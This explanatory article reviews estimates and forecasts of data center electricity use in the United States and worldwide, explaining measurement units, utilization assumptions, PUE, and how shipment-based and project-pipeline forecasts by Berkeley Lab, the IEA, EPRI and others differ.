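# Data centers' share of electricity demand and projections of AI power use

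## Measuring how much electricity data centers use now

A data center is a building that houses servers, the computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere, along with the cooling and power equipment they need. Banks, shops and websites have depended on them for decades. More recently, companies have been filling data centers with accelerators, chips that specialize in the calculations behind artificial intelligence and draw far more power than ordinary processors. As a result, the share of a country's electricity that goes to data centers now appears in senators' letters and newspaper headlines.

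Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), and about 4.7% in 2024, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Both teams work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center in California. The lab's latest projection for 2030 ranges from 9.5% to 15.3%. All of these figures, including those for past years, are estimates rather than meter readings, and they can change.

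### Units, and one conversion

Electricity use is an amount of energy over a period, usually a year. A convenient unit for a whole country is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in gigawatts (GW) for large loads. Dividing a year's electricity use by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average load. A steady load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

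Most of the confusion comes from the word "capacity," which has at least two meanings here. Critical IT capacity is the power a data center can deliver to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Interconnection capacity is the maximum power the data center has asked its utility to let it draw, and it is usually well above the average load.

The 2024 estimate for US data centers is 192 TWh, which is an average load of about 22 GW when divided by 8,760 hours. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers draw, on average, about half of their interconnection capacity, which implies a capacity of about 44 GW. The same data centers may therefore be reported as 22 GW or 44 GW, depending on whether the figure is average load or interconnection capacity.

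The 50% utilization figure is uncertain. Smith and colleagues attribute the low utilization to spare equipment and maintenance, but concede that nobody has documented it well. The International Energy Agency (IEA) adds that operators fill a new building with servers gradually and often request an oversized connection at the start. The 192 TWh would correspond to 37 GW of connections at 60% utilization and 55 GW at 40%.

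Shehabi and colleagues convert their forecast for 2028, 325 to 580 TWh, into a "total power demand" of 74 to 132 GW. These figures are capacities, because the conversion assumes 50% utilization. The average load would be 37 to 66 GW. A reader who multiplied 132 GW by the 8,760 hours in a year would get about 1,160 TWh, twice the top of the forecast range.

The last tool is power usage effectiveness (PUE): a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. The minimum is 1.0. Smith and colleagues estimate a US average of 1.45 for 2024, so for every kilowatt-hour that reached a server, disk or switch, another 0.45 went to cooling, power conversion and the like. Of the 22 GW average load, then, about 15 GW reached computing equipment. (Critical IT capacity must be higher than 15 GW, since servers rarely if ever draw the full wattage on their specification sheets.)

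### Nobody meters the total

Utilities know what they bill each data center. But federal surveys of their sales generally sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026), so data centers aren't counted separately. Operators also dislike publishing figures for individual sites.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistics agency for energy, acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use. In November 2026 it proposed a survey to do so. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the yearly form would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt and go to about 1,400 respondents. The first round, in 2027, would collect data for 2026. EIA would publish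 only aggregate figures, and its notice leaves open whether companies would have to respond.

In March 2026, EIA launched voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies (EIA 2026). In a letter replying to two senators, its administrator called the pilots a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey. The administrator also promised questions about on-site generation, the power that data centers produce for themselves, which utilities' sales figures leave out.

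For now everyone relies on models. Berkeley Lab counts the equipment that manufacturers ship, multiplies it by the power each device draws, and adds cooling and losses. Its record looks like this, with the 2014 figure from Berkeley Lab's summary of the 2024 edition:

| Year | US data center electricity use | Share of US electricity | Average load | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 58 TWh | about 1.5% | 6.6 GW | Berkeley Lab |
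| 2018 | 76 TWh | 1.9% | 8.7 GW | Shehabi and colleagues |
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% | 20 GW | Shehabi and colleagues |
| 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7% | 22 GW | Smith and colleagues |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable because they come from different editions of the same model. By the time Smith and colleagues updated the model, analysts had cut their counts of graphics chips shipped in 2023 and 2024. The team also revised its assumptions about the power that servers draw during inference (running a finished AI model for users). The updated estimates for earlier years were slightly lower. Smith and colleagues put growth from 2023 to 2024 at 14%, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023 and a share nearer 4.2%. Comparing the older 2023 estimate of 176 TWh with the 192 TWh for 2024 gives growth of only 9%.

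The lab has made larger corrections. In 2016 it put US use in 2014 at about 70 TWh, but its 2024 edition cut that figure to 58 TWh, 17% less. Shehabi and colleagues explain that more servers than they had thought were still in small in-house rooms, doing less work. They had also projected the wattage of some very large machines along a growth trend that no real product followed. Given that revision, an error of 10% or 15% in today's total would not be unusual.

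The totals also exclude cryptocurrency mining, which EIA estimated used about 70 TWh in 2023, according to Shehabi and colleagues. Including it would raise the 2023 total by 40%.

The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, with use by AI-focused data centers up 50%. That implies about 415 TWh in 2024, of which the United States would account for a bit under half, though this share is rough because it mixes two models. World totals warrant more caution than US ones. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* describes a review he co-wrote of 258 estimates from 46 publications that appeared between 2007 and 2021. The review found only two research groups with credible global models. One is the group around Eric Masanet, an energy researcher whose best-known paper explains why data centers' electricity use barely grew for most of the 2010s.

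### The flat decade and how it ended

US data centers roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005. Growth then slowed, and from about 2010 their use stayed nearly flat at around 60 TWh a year, even as people moved their photos, films and office work online.

Several widely cited studies missed this. They assumed that electricity use must rise along with demand for data center services, and extrapolated from an indicator such as internet traffic. They concluded that the world's data centers had doubled their electricity use in a decade and would triple or quadruple it in the next. For *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, published in *Science*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) instead estimated how many servers, storage drives and network devices were running, how much electricity each used, and how much the buildings added.

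*Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020), which summarizes research Koomey co-wrote, reports that data centers used 194 TWh of electricity in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Computing work is often divided into compute instances, or virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers and can share one physical server. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level, while data center traffic rose elevenfold and installed storage capacity 26-fold.

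These numbers fit together. If 6.5 times the computing needs 1.06 times the electricity, each instance needs about 16% of what it did before, which works out to a fall of roughly 20% a year. Koomey lists where it came from:

- The energy intensity of servers fell by a factor of four.
- The number of servers per workload fell by a factor of five.
- Storage drives used almost ten times less energy per terabyte.
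- PUE dropped by 25%.

Older servers drew close to their maximum power even when idle, so a company with a roomful of half-idle machines paid for nearly full power on all of them. Moving the work to a large cloud facility, where a few busy machines did the job of many half-idle ones, removed that waste, but a company can make that move only once. Masanet and colleagues claimed only that the remaining potential for efficiency gains could absorb one more doubling of demand, if industry and governments kept pushing. In Northwestern University's *data centers use less energy than you think* (2020), Masanet warned that energy use could rise sharply later in the decade.

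According to Shehabi and colleagues, the turn had already come in 2017, when the number of installed servers began to grow and AI servers with graphics chips became common enough to affect the total. AI servers' electricity use rose from under 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023. Conventional servers' use doubled, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023. This increase accounted for about two fifths of the growth in server electricity over those years, and probably a little more, since the 2026 revision mostly trimmed the estimates for AI servers.

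Berkeley Lab did not predict this growth either. Its 2016 report had a "current trends" scenario in which US data center electricity use stayed constant through 2020, and other scenarios in which it fell. The lab's later estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than all of these scenarios. Counting hardware produced much better estimates of past use than extrapolating from traffic did, but it did not help predict the arrival of a new kind of hardware.

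If world use had doubled from 194 TWh, as the extrapolators believed, their starting point would have been about 390 TWh, and tripling that gives nearly 1,200 TWh. IEA's central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh. Their forecast therefore looks more plausible now than it did in 2020, although they got the starting point wrong by nearly half and said little about the chips that are driving the growth.

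The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten each year, far faster than anything in the 2010s. If every conventional internet search became a simple AI text query, the total would be under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centers use. But people are taking up video generation, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents that carry out long jobs on their own, which can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Total electricity use is therefore rising despite the larger gains per task, whereas gains of 20% a year were enough to keep it flat in the 2010s.

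### How much cooling can still save

Smith and colleagues estimate that the average PUE of US data centers fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, and they expect it to reach 1.36 in 2030. Most of the recent fall occurred because more computing now happens in facilities that were efficient from the start, especially those that cool AI servers with liquid. For facilities that house AI equipment, they model a PUE of 1.145 in 2024 and 1.136 in 2030.

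US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 at a PUE of 1.45, so their computers used about 132 TWh. If every data center had matched those AI facilities' PUE of 1.145 with the same computers inside, the total would have been 152 TWh, a saving of 40 TWh or 21%. That saving would offset about one year of growth, since Smith and colleagues put the increase in total use from 2024 to 2025 at 22%.

The expected improvement is much smaller. Lowering power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 1.45 to 1.36 with the 2024 equipment would save about 12 TWh, or 6%. In the AI facilities, which account for most of the new load, even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would bring a one-time saving of only 13%, and the planned reduction from 1.145 to 1.136 would save less than 1%.

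Real data centers are probably less efficient than the model assumes. Shehabi and colleagues simulate cooling systems that run as designed, which they admit is rare. They mention data centers where some air conditioners humidify the room while others dehumidify it. Mytton gives an industry average power usage effectiveness of 1.58 for 2023, compared with the lab's modeled 1.4. The industry average fell from 2.5 in 2007 but has been flat in recent years. If it were also 1.58 in 2024, the same computers would bring the national total to 209 TWh.

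PUE is also limited because it counts all electricity that reaches a server as useful, including the power the server draws while idle. Lowering PUE can increase water use, because evaporative cooling generally uses less electricity than waterless cooling but much more water.

### A check from outside

A Harvard-led team has tried to estimate the total a different way. It looked for every US "hyperscale" data center it could verify (the warehouse-sized kind that big cloud companies run), recorded each one's location and building footprint, and converted estimated power capacity into electricity use. Fortune reports that the team found 403 sites using about 82 TWh a year, or about 2% of US electricity.

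That is well under half of Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh, but the two figures don't conflict. The Harvard count is best read as a lower bound because it leaves out company server rooms, smaller facilities, and any hyperscale site the team could not confirm. It is also calculated from capacity, so the doubts about utilization that apply to the 50% above apply here too.

The emissions figures that companies publish are hard to use as a second check on electricity consumption because there are two ways to count them. Location-based emissions use the average mix of power plants on the local grid. Market-based emissions give the company credit for the clean electricity it has contracted to buy, even if that electricity goes elsewhere. A company with enough wind and solar contracts can report market-based emissions close to zero while its servers run on whatever the local grid supplies.

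Shehabi and colleagues used location-based emissions accounting, which ignores purchase contracts. They attribute about 61 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent to the 176 TWh that data centers used in 2023, or roughly 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly the US average. The Harvard team's 26 million tons for 82 TWh comes to about 0.32 kg per kilowatt-hour. Readers can therefore estimate electricity use at least roughly from a location-based figure, but hardly at all from a market-based one.

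### Small nationally, large locally

Of the 403 sites in the Harvard count, 142 are in Virginia. They used the equivalent of 15.5% of all the electricity that utilities sold in the state in 2024. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. These figures can both be right, because Dominion's covers data centers of every size as a share of its own sales, a year later, while the Harvard figure covers only large, verified sites as a share of statewide sales. Dominion's figure is the better guide to how much demand data centers place on a grid today, because a utility knows who its customers are. However, it describes only one company's territory, and people often quote it as if it were the share for all of Virginia.

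Data centers' share of Oregon's electricity use rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, Fortune reports, citing analyses by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia. ECOnorthwest also associates data centers with about 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025.

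## Forecasting from chip and server shipments

Berkeley Lab makes equipment-based forecasts of electricity use with the same model it uses to estimate past use, but it replaces past shipments with market analysts' projections of future shipments.

### From shipments to electricity

Smith and colleagues take most of their shipment data from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. Yearly server shipments grow from 5.9 million in 2024 to 10.6 million in 2030, and accelerator shipments from just over 7 million to 19 million.

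Analysts rarely see chip counts, so they estimate revenue from chip sales and divide it by an average price. Customers place orders only six months to two years ahead. Since the lab's 2024 edition, forecasts of 2030 accelerator shipments have fallen by as much as half, but revenue forecasts have risen because buyers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. IDC therefore converts future high-end chips into equivalents of a recent Nvidia model, the B300, based on how much silicon they contain. Power grows with silicon area, so a lower chip count doesn't necessarily mean less electricity.

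The next step is to estimate the installed base, which is all the servers running in a given year. The team takes the previous year's installed base, adds new shipments and subtracts the servers that have reached the end of their assumed life, which is five years for servers with accelerators. The installed base of AI servers grows from about 4 million in 2024 to nearly 19 million in 2030.

Each server has a rated power, the most it could draw if every component ran flat out at once. Real servers draw less, so the team estimates an average over the year:

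average power = operational power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Operational power is what the server draws while working, and utilization is roughly the fraction of the year it spends working. Shehabi and colleagues set operational power at 70% of rated power. In the nine training jobs they had measurements for, servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips drew an average of 4.6 to 7.8 kW, against a rated 10.2 kW. They set idle power at 20% of rated power, after a test server drew about 18% when idle.

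That H100 server draws 7.14 kW when operating and 2.04 kW when idle. If it trains models at 80% utilization, its average power is 7.14 × 0.8 + 2.04 × 0.2, or 6.12 kW. Over 8,760 hours it uses about 53,600 kWh. Multiplying by 1.145, the PUE that the lab models for AI facilities, gives about 61,400 kWh a year.

The same server draws much less when it runs finished models for users, and how much less depends on the edition of the report:

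| Use of the server | Utilization | Idle power, share of rated | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 20% | 6.1 kW |
| Inference, 2024 edition | 40% | 20% | 4.1 kW |
| Inference, 2026 edition, value for 2030 | 20% | 20% | 3.1 kW |
| Inference, 2026 edition, high case | 30% | 30% | 4.3 kW |

At 20% utilization, more than half of the electricity goes to a server that is waiting for work.

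### Which assumptions move the result

In 2024 Shehabi and colleagues forecast that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12.0% of the country's electricity. Much of that range came from the difference between two IDC forecasts of chip shipments. The lower one assumed that the burst of AI activity in late 2024 would not last.

The June 2026 update has a central forecast, which the 2024 edition lacked: 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. Its figure for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the older range. Smith and colleagues also changed one assumption, or a related pair, at a time:

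| Case | Electricity use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 649 TWh | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh | 10.5% |
| Four-year accelerator life | 590 TWh | 10.7% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | 12.1% |
| Higher idle power and inference utilization | 782 TWh | 14.2% |
| All low values together | 521 TWh | 9.5% |
| All high values together | 843 TWh | 15.3% |

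Electricity use is lower in the four-year case because Smith and colleagues hold purchases constant, so earlier retirements leave fewer machines running in any given year. They reason that buyers already take expected lifetimes into account. If companies instead bought replacements for chips that failed early, most of that saving would disappear.

The case with more custom chips covers processors that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use. Because IDC reports only world totals for these chips, the lab assigns all of them to the United States. Google sells computing time on such chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan, among other places, so the reference forecast is probably a little high on this count.

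The largest change, 133 TWh, comes from raising idle power from 20% to 30% of rated power and inference utilization from 20% to 30%, with no extra hardware. There is hardly any evidence for either pair of numbers. The 40% utilization in the 2024 edition came from conversations with industry experts. The lower figure in 2026 came from further conversations, in which several experts explained that companies must own enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many of them underused the rest of the day. That is a good reason to expect low utilization, but Smith and colleagues still have no verifiable data on how low it is.

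Idle power is also in dispute. Some experts suggested that it could reach 50% of rated power in commercial AI data centers, where operators keep servers more active so that they respond quickly. A hardware architect at a chip manufacturer confirmed the 20% figure but did not confirm how customers set up the machines after delivery.

If the 50% figure were right, the H100 server in the example would average 5.5 kW on inference, nearly as much as in training. AI servers account for 55% of the 649 TWh, and inference for about four fifths of that, or about 286 TWh. Raising inference use by 80% and adding cooling would bring the total to roughly 910 TWh, well above the lab's range of 521 to 843 TWh. The same method gives about 780 TWh for the lab's own high-inference case, so it seems to approximate the full model well. The lab's range is therefore better read as the result of particular assumptions,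 and actual use could fall outside it.

The percentages also depend on how much electricity everyone else uses, which the lab bases on a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The forecast implies that demand outside data centers will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030. If it grew by half as much, data centers' 649 TWh would be about 13% of US electricity instead of 11.8%.

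### The IEA's world projection

The IEA also builds its projections from server shipments, using data from the research firm Omdia. In its central case, data centers worldwide use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global electricity demand. AI-focused data centers use about 465 TWh of that, roughly three times as much as in 2025 (IEA, 2026). Yearly accelerator shipments grow by a factor of 2.2 over the same period.

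This is almost the same projection as the year before. In 2025 the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* put use in 2030 at 945 TWh and described three alternatives to the central case:

- In the Lift-Off case, people adopt AI faster and supply chains keep up. Use triples between 2024 and 2030, where the central case has it slightly more than doubling, and passes 1,700 TWh in 2035, about 45% above the central case.
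- In the High Efficiency case, demand for AI is the same as in the central case, but better software and hardware hold use to about 970 TWh in 2035.
- In the Headwinds case, adoption disappoints and local bottlenecks delay construction. Use levels off at around 700 TWh.

Technology companies have sharply increased their spending since then, but the IEA left its central case nearly unchanged because of physical limits, above all a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Analysts it cites estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, and a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. These limits are the strongest argument for equipment-based forecasts in the short run, because companies can announce more data centers than the available chips can fill.

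IEA (2024) estimated that data centers, cryptocurrencies and AI used about 460 TWh worldwide in 2022 and said the total could exceed 1,000 TWh in 2026. Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* identifies the 1,000 TWh figure as the worst case. The IEA now estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025. Another year of 17% growth would bring that to about 570 TWh in 2026.

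Differences in scope explain part of the gap. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024* gives a later estimate for 2022 of only 240 to 340 TWh, which excludes cryptocurrency mining and data networks. But scope can't explain the whole gap, because mining would have to use more than 400 TWh in 2026 to make up the difference, nearly as much as the IEA's 2022 figure for data centers, cryptocurrencies and AI together.

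The same IEA report's forecast for the United States was too low. It projected that data centers' electricity use would grow from 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026 (S&P Global, 2024). Smith and colleagues estimate that use was 192 TWh in 2024 and would grow by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching about 300 TWh. The IEA started from too high a figure but expected too little growth, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

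### SemiAnalysis's forecast and a count of chips

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, forecasts capacity instead of energy. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) explain the method with an imaginary cluster of 20,480 H100 chips. An eight-chip server needs 10,200 W, or 1,275 W per chip. Storage, management servers and network switches raise the total to 1,389 W per chip.

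1. The cluster needs 20,480 × 1,389 W, or 28.4 MW of critical IT capacity.
2. At 80% utilization of that capacity, the equipment draws 22.8 MW on average.
3. At a PUE of 1.25, the whole facility draws 28.4 MW on average.
4. Over a year, that comes to about 249,000 MWh, or a quarter of a terawatt-hour.

The first and third results match only because 0.8 × 1.25 happens to equal 1.

Patel and colleagues treat 10.2 kW as the server's expected power in normal operation, whereas Berkeley Lab treats it as a maximum that the server never reaches. After the 80% adjustment, SemiAnalysis's server averages about 8.2 kW, which is a third more than the lab's training server and more than the average of any of the nine training jobs while running. That margin is sensible for deciding how much electrical equipment to buy, but it probably overstates energy use.

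Patel and colleagues added up such needs for every chip they expected manufacturers to ship. They forecast that the world's data centers would need 96 GW of critical IT capacity in 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023. AI would take about 40 GW of the 2026 total. They rightly criticized the IEA's early-2024 report for expecting AI data centers to use only 90 TWh in 2026, since the IEA's current figures imply that AI-focused data centers already used about 150 TWh in 2025.

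Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, provides a way to check the 40 GW. It estimates that running all the AI chips the major manufacturers sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, an article in The Decoder (2026), gives "over 10 gigawatts" for the same database. That figure appears to leave out the overhead, since 30 divided by 2.5 is 12.

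SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI make nearly the same allowance for overhead. An H100 is rated at 700 W, so SemiAnalysis's 1,389 W is about twice the chip's own power, and a PUE of 1.25 brings the multiple to 2.5. Epoch AI's 30 GW for the end of 2025 includes cooling and other building loads, while SemiAnalysis counts only critical IT capacity. Dividing Epoch AI's figure by 1.25 removes those loads and leaves 24 GW.

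Chipmakers would have to add 16 GW during 2026 to reach 40 GW, well within the 25 GW a year that memory production can support. The SemiAnalysis forecast has held up well and may prove too low. However, Epoch AI counts chips sold, including some that have failed or are not yet in a building with power.

Both numbers measure capacity, not average load. If all 30 GW ran at full power all year, AI chips and the equipment around them would use 263 TWh, far more than the roughly 150 TWh that the IEA's figures imply for AI-focused data centers in 2025. At the utilization and PUE of the SemiAnalysis example, 96 GW of critical IT capacity would use about 840 TWh in 2026, compared with about 570 TWh on the IEA's path. The 96 GW and the 570 TWh could both be right if data centers use only about half of their critical IT capacity on average.

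### De Vries's shortcut

In 2023 the Dutch researcher Alex de Vries published a much simpler estimate in the *Joule* article *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*. De Vries took a projection that Nvidia would ship 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027 and multiplied it by their rated power, 6.5 kW for an older model and 10.2 kW for the H100 server. Running continuously, those servers would use 85 to 134 TWh a year.

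De Vries's estimate of 134 TWh is too high in assuming that servers run at full power all year. Using Berkeley Lab's averages of 30% to 60% of rated power would reduce it to between 40 and 80 TWh. But de Vries also left out cooling and counted only one manufacturer's shipments from a single year, while the servers installed in 2027 will include several years of shipments from several companies.

De Vries, now de Vries-Gao, later estimated that AI could use up to 82 TWh in 2025, according to IO+'s *AI's energy addiction threatens climate targets and our grid*. That nearly reaches the bottom of the 2027 range two years early. The shortcut gave a reasonable order of magnitude, but leaving out hardware growth turned out to matter more than ignoring idle time.

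### Energy per query

The other shortcut starts from the energy used per chatbot request. De Vries's article also popularized the figure of 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request, which is based on a SemiAnalysis estimate that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers in early 2023. If all of them ran constantly at their full power of 6.5 kW, they would use 564 MWh a day, which de Vries divided by 195 million daily requests.

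Recent figures are about a tenth of that. Google reports 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini models. This includes the AI chips, supporting processors and memory, idle reserve machines, and cooling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query but didn't say what that covers. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* models large, well-run deployments and estimates a median of 0.31 Wh, with half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

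Some of the fall from 2.9 Wh is real. Google says its energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* explains that the rest comes from differences in what people measure. For example, a laboratory test may run one query at a time, while a commercial service processes many together on the same chips. The Microsoft study finds that prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high for reasons like this.

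Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries can also give the wrong total. Suppose that 99 queries in 100 use 0.24 Wh and one starts a long job that uses 50 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the average is 0.74 Wh, so the actual total is about three times the estimate.

Even a high average energy per query explains only a small part of data centers' electricity use. The IEA estimates that replacing every internet search with an AI query would use under 4 TWh a year. This assumes 10 billion queries a day, about four times ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, at 1 Wh each, or about 3.6 TWh a year. At the older estimate of 2.9 Wh per query, the total would be about 10.6 TWh, or 2% of what data centers use.

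Agents and video could use much more electricity than text answers. In the IEA's comparison of open models, a text answer takes between 0.05 and 0.31 Wh, while a task in which an agent makes several calls to a reasoning model takes about 50 Wh, counting only the graphics chips. A billion of these agent tasks a day would use about 18 TWh a year. A billion videos a day would use 88 TWh a year if each took a thousand times Google's figure for a text prompt. In *Powering the Digital Economy*, an IEA presentation, Kauf (2026) argues that the agency's projected growth depends on such new uses.

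It would take about 8 billion agent tasks a day to reach the 150 TWh that AI-focused data centers used in 2025, or perhaps 3 billion with Epoch AI's multiplier for everything around the chips. That is hard to imagine if a person starts each task, but less so if software starts most of them. The actual number of tasks is unknown, and no company that publishes energy per query has said how it will divide its planned capacity among text, video, agents and training. Some computing also never reaches users. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use many times more computing on experiments and unreleased models than on final training runs.

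## Forecasting from planned projects, and comparing forecasts that disagree

Pipeline-based forecasts start from construction sites and announced plans instead of chip orders. Developers don't finish everything they announce, so the forecaster's main task is deciding how many projects to count.

### EPRI's three scenarios

The best-known recent example comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for electric utilities. Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, compiled data for each state on data centers that were operating, under construction or planned. They then assumed how much of each group would be running by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the rates:

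| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

The range from Low to High is about 380 to 790 TWh, up from 177 to 192 TWh in 2024.

Counting projects gives capacity, which EPRI then has to convert into energy. Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, in *Powering Intelligence*, a short brief on the same work, put nominal IT capacity at 35 to 44 GW in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. In the Low case, 380 TWh is an average load of 43 GW, or 77% of the 56 GW. In the High case the ratio is 68%. The same division for 2024 gives somewhere around half. (These ratios run a little high because the load includes cooling and the IT capacity doesn't.)

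So in these scenarios, data centers add capacity and also use each gigawatt more fully. Fuller use is plausible for AI training, which keeps machines busy. But if average load were only 55% of IT capacity, the High case would come to about 640 TWh instead of 790.

In May 2024, EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) set out four scenarios in which data centers would use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, according to S&P Global. EPRI says its projections have since risen by about 60%, mainly because announced projects and construction surged over 18 months, especially for large AI sites. The 60% probably refers to a later set of 2024 scenarios, since the projected shares have nearly doubled and Scott (2026), in the EPRI presentation *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, compares the new scenarios with three older ones, not four.

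Data centers already use about a quarter of Virginia's electricity. Blanford and Wilson, who also wrote the white paper, expect that share to reach 39% to 57% by 2030, and the American Public Power Association repeats those figures from EPRI's announcement. EPRI's FAQs give 41% to 59%. Blanford and Wilson's own range is the better one to quote, though the two-point difference is small compared with the gap between the Low and High scenarios. In the Medium scenario, data centers' share passes 20% in seven more states: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming.

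### How utilities forecast, and the end of flat demand

Utilities must decide years ahead which power plants and lines to build. In many states they publish an integrated resource plan, which starts from a demand forecast and compares ways of meeting it. Forecasters can use long statistical records to predict demand from homes and small businesses, but those records are little help with a single data center that may need as much power as a city and may end up being built in another state.

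*Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), from the consultancy Grid Strategies, lists what a forecaster has to estimate for each planned project: the chance that it opens, how its peak load will compare with the load it requested, its opening date, how fast it ramps up, and its load factor, which is average load divided by peak load.

Suppose a developer asks for 500 MW. The utility thinks the project has a 50% chance of opening, and expects its demand to peak at 70% of the request and to reach half of that peak by 2030. The utility's forecast for 2030 should include 500 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 88 MW of peak demand. At a load factor of 80%, which Duke Energy uses for planning, that is 0.6 TWh a year. A forecaster who assumed the project would draw the full 500 MW constantly would get 4.4 TWh, seven times as much.

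US electricity use grew by 0.8% a year in the 2000s and 0.2% a year in the 2010s. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a guide for the Bipartisan Policy Center, still found no rapid growth in national use through 2023, when it fell slightly.

In 2022, utilities' forecasts of five-year growth in summer peak demand totaled 24 GW. By November 2025 the total was 166 GW, with data centers accounting for about 90 GW. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) estimates that this growth would raise the peak 20% above its 2025 level. Texas's grid operator expects its own peak to rise by 62%.

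In the same forecasts, total electricity use grows by 5.7% a year, to roughly 5,600 or 5,700 TWh in 2030. The forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which Berkeley Lab uses, is about 5,500 TWh.

Wilson and colleagues think their own total is too high because utilities have overstated data center growth by roughly 25 GW. Chip shipments and a database of scheduled projects point to growth of about 65 GW. They also calculate that the new demand would need a load factor of 96%, compared with 82% for Dominion's large data centers in Virginia in 2024.

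EIA expects total US electricity use to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). To reach the utilities' total, use would then have to grow by 7% or 8% a year for the three years after 2027, a pace last seen in the 1960s.

### Requests that never become load

Developers usually ask several utilities about rates and incentives before they choose a site, so one data center can appear in several utilities' forecasts. Koomey and colleagues point out that nobody publishes a national list that would reveal the duplicates. Nvidia funded their guide and, as a chipmaker, has reasons to want less concern about electricity use, but a policy director at the American Public Power Association also told Utility Dive that developers commonly "shop around" the same project.

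S&P Global reported in October 2025 that American Electric Power, which serves 11 states, had customer commitments for 24 GW of new demand by 2030 and requests for 190 GW. The company bases its forecast on the commitments. Its Ohio subsidiary makes large new data centers pay for up to 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the company's new tariff was eliminating duplicate and speculative requests.

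Duplicates should distort EPRI's scenarios less than they distort a raw list of requests, because a building under construction has only one site and EPRI counts at most 30% of early plans.

Even when data centers are built, EPRI warns that they ramp up over several years and that their peak demand usually stays well below their stated maximum. Berkeley Lab assumes that their average load is only half of their interconnection capacity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects operators of proposed sites above 100 MW to use only 25% of the planned power.

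Utilities have a reasonable reply, which the consultancy E3 (2025) sets out. If they forecast too much demand, customers pay for equipment they don't need, but if they forecast too little, the grid becomes less reliable and the region loses investment. Shortages are hard to fix quickly because power plants and transmission lines often take longer to build than data centers.

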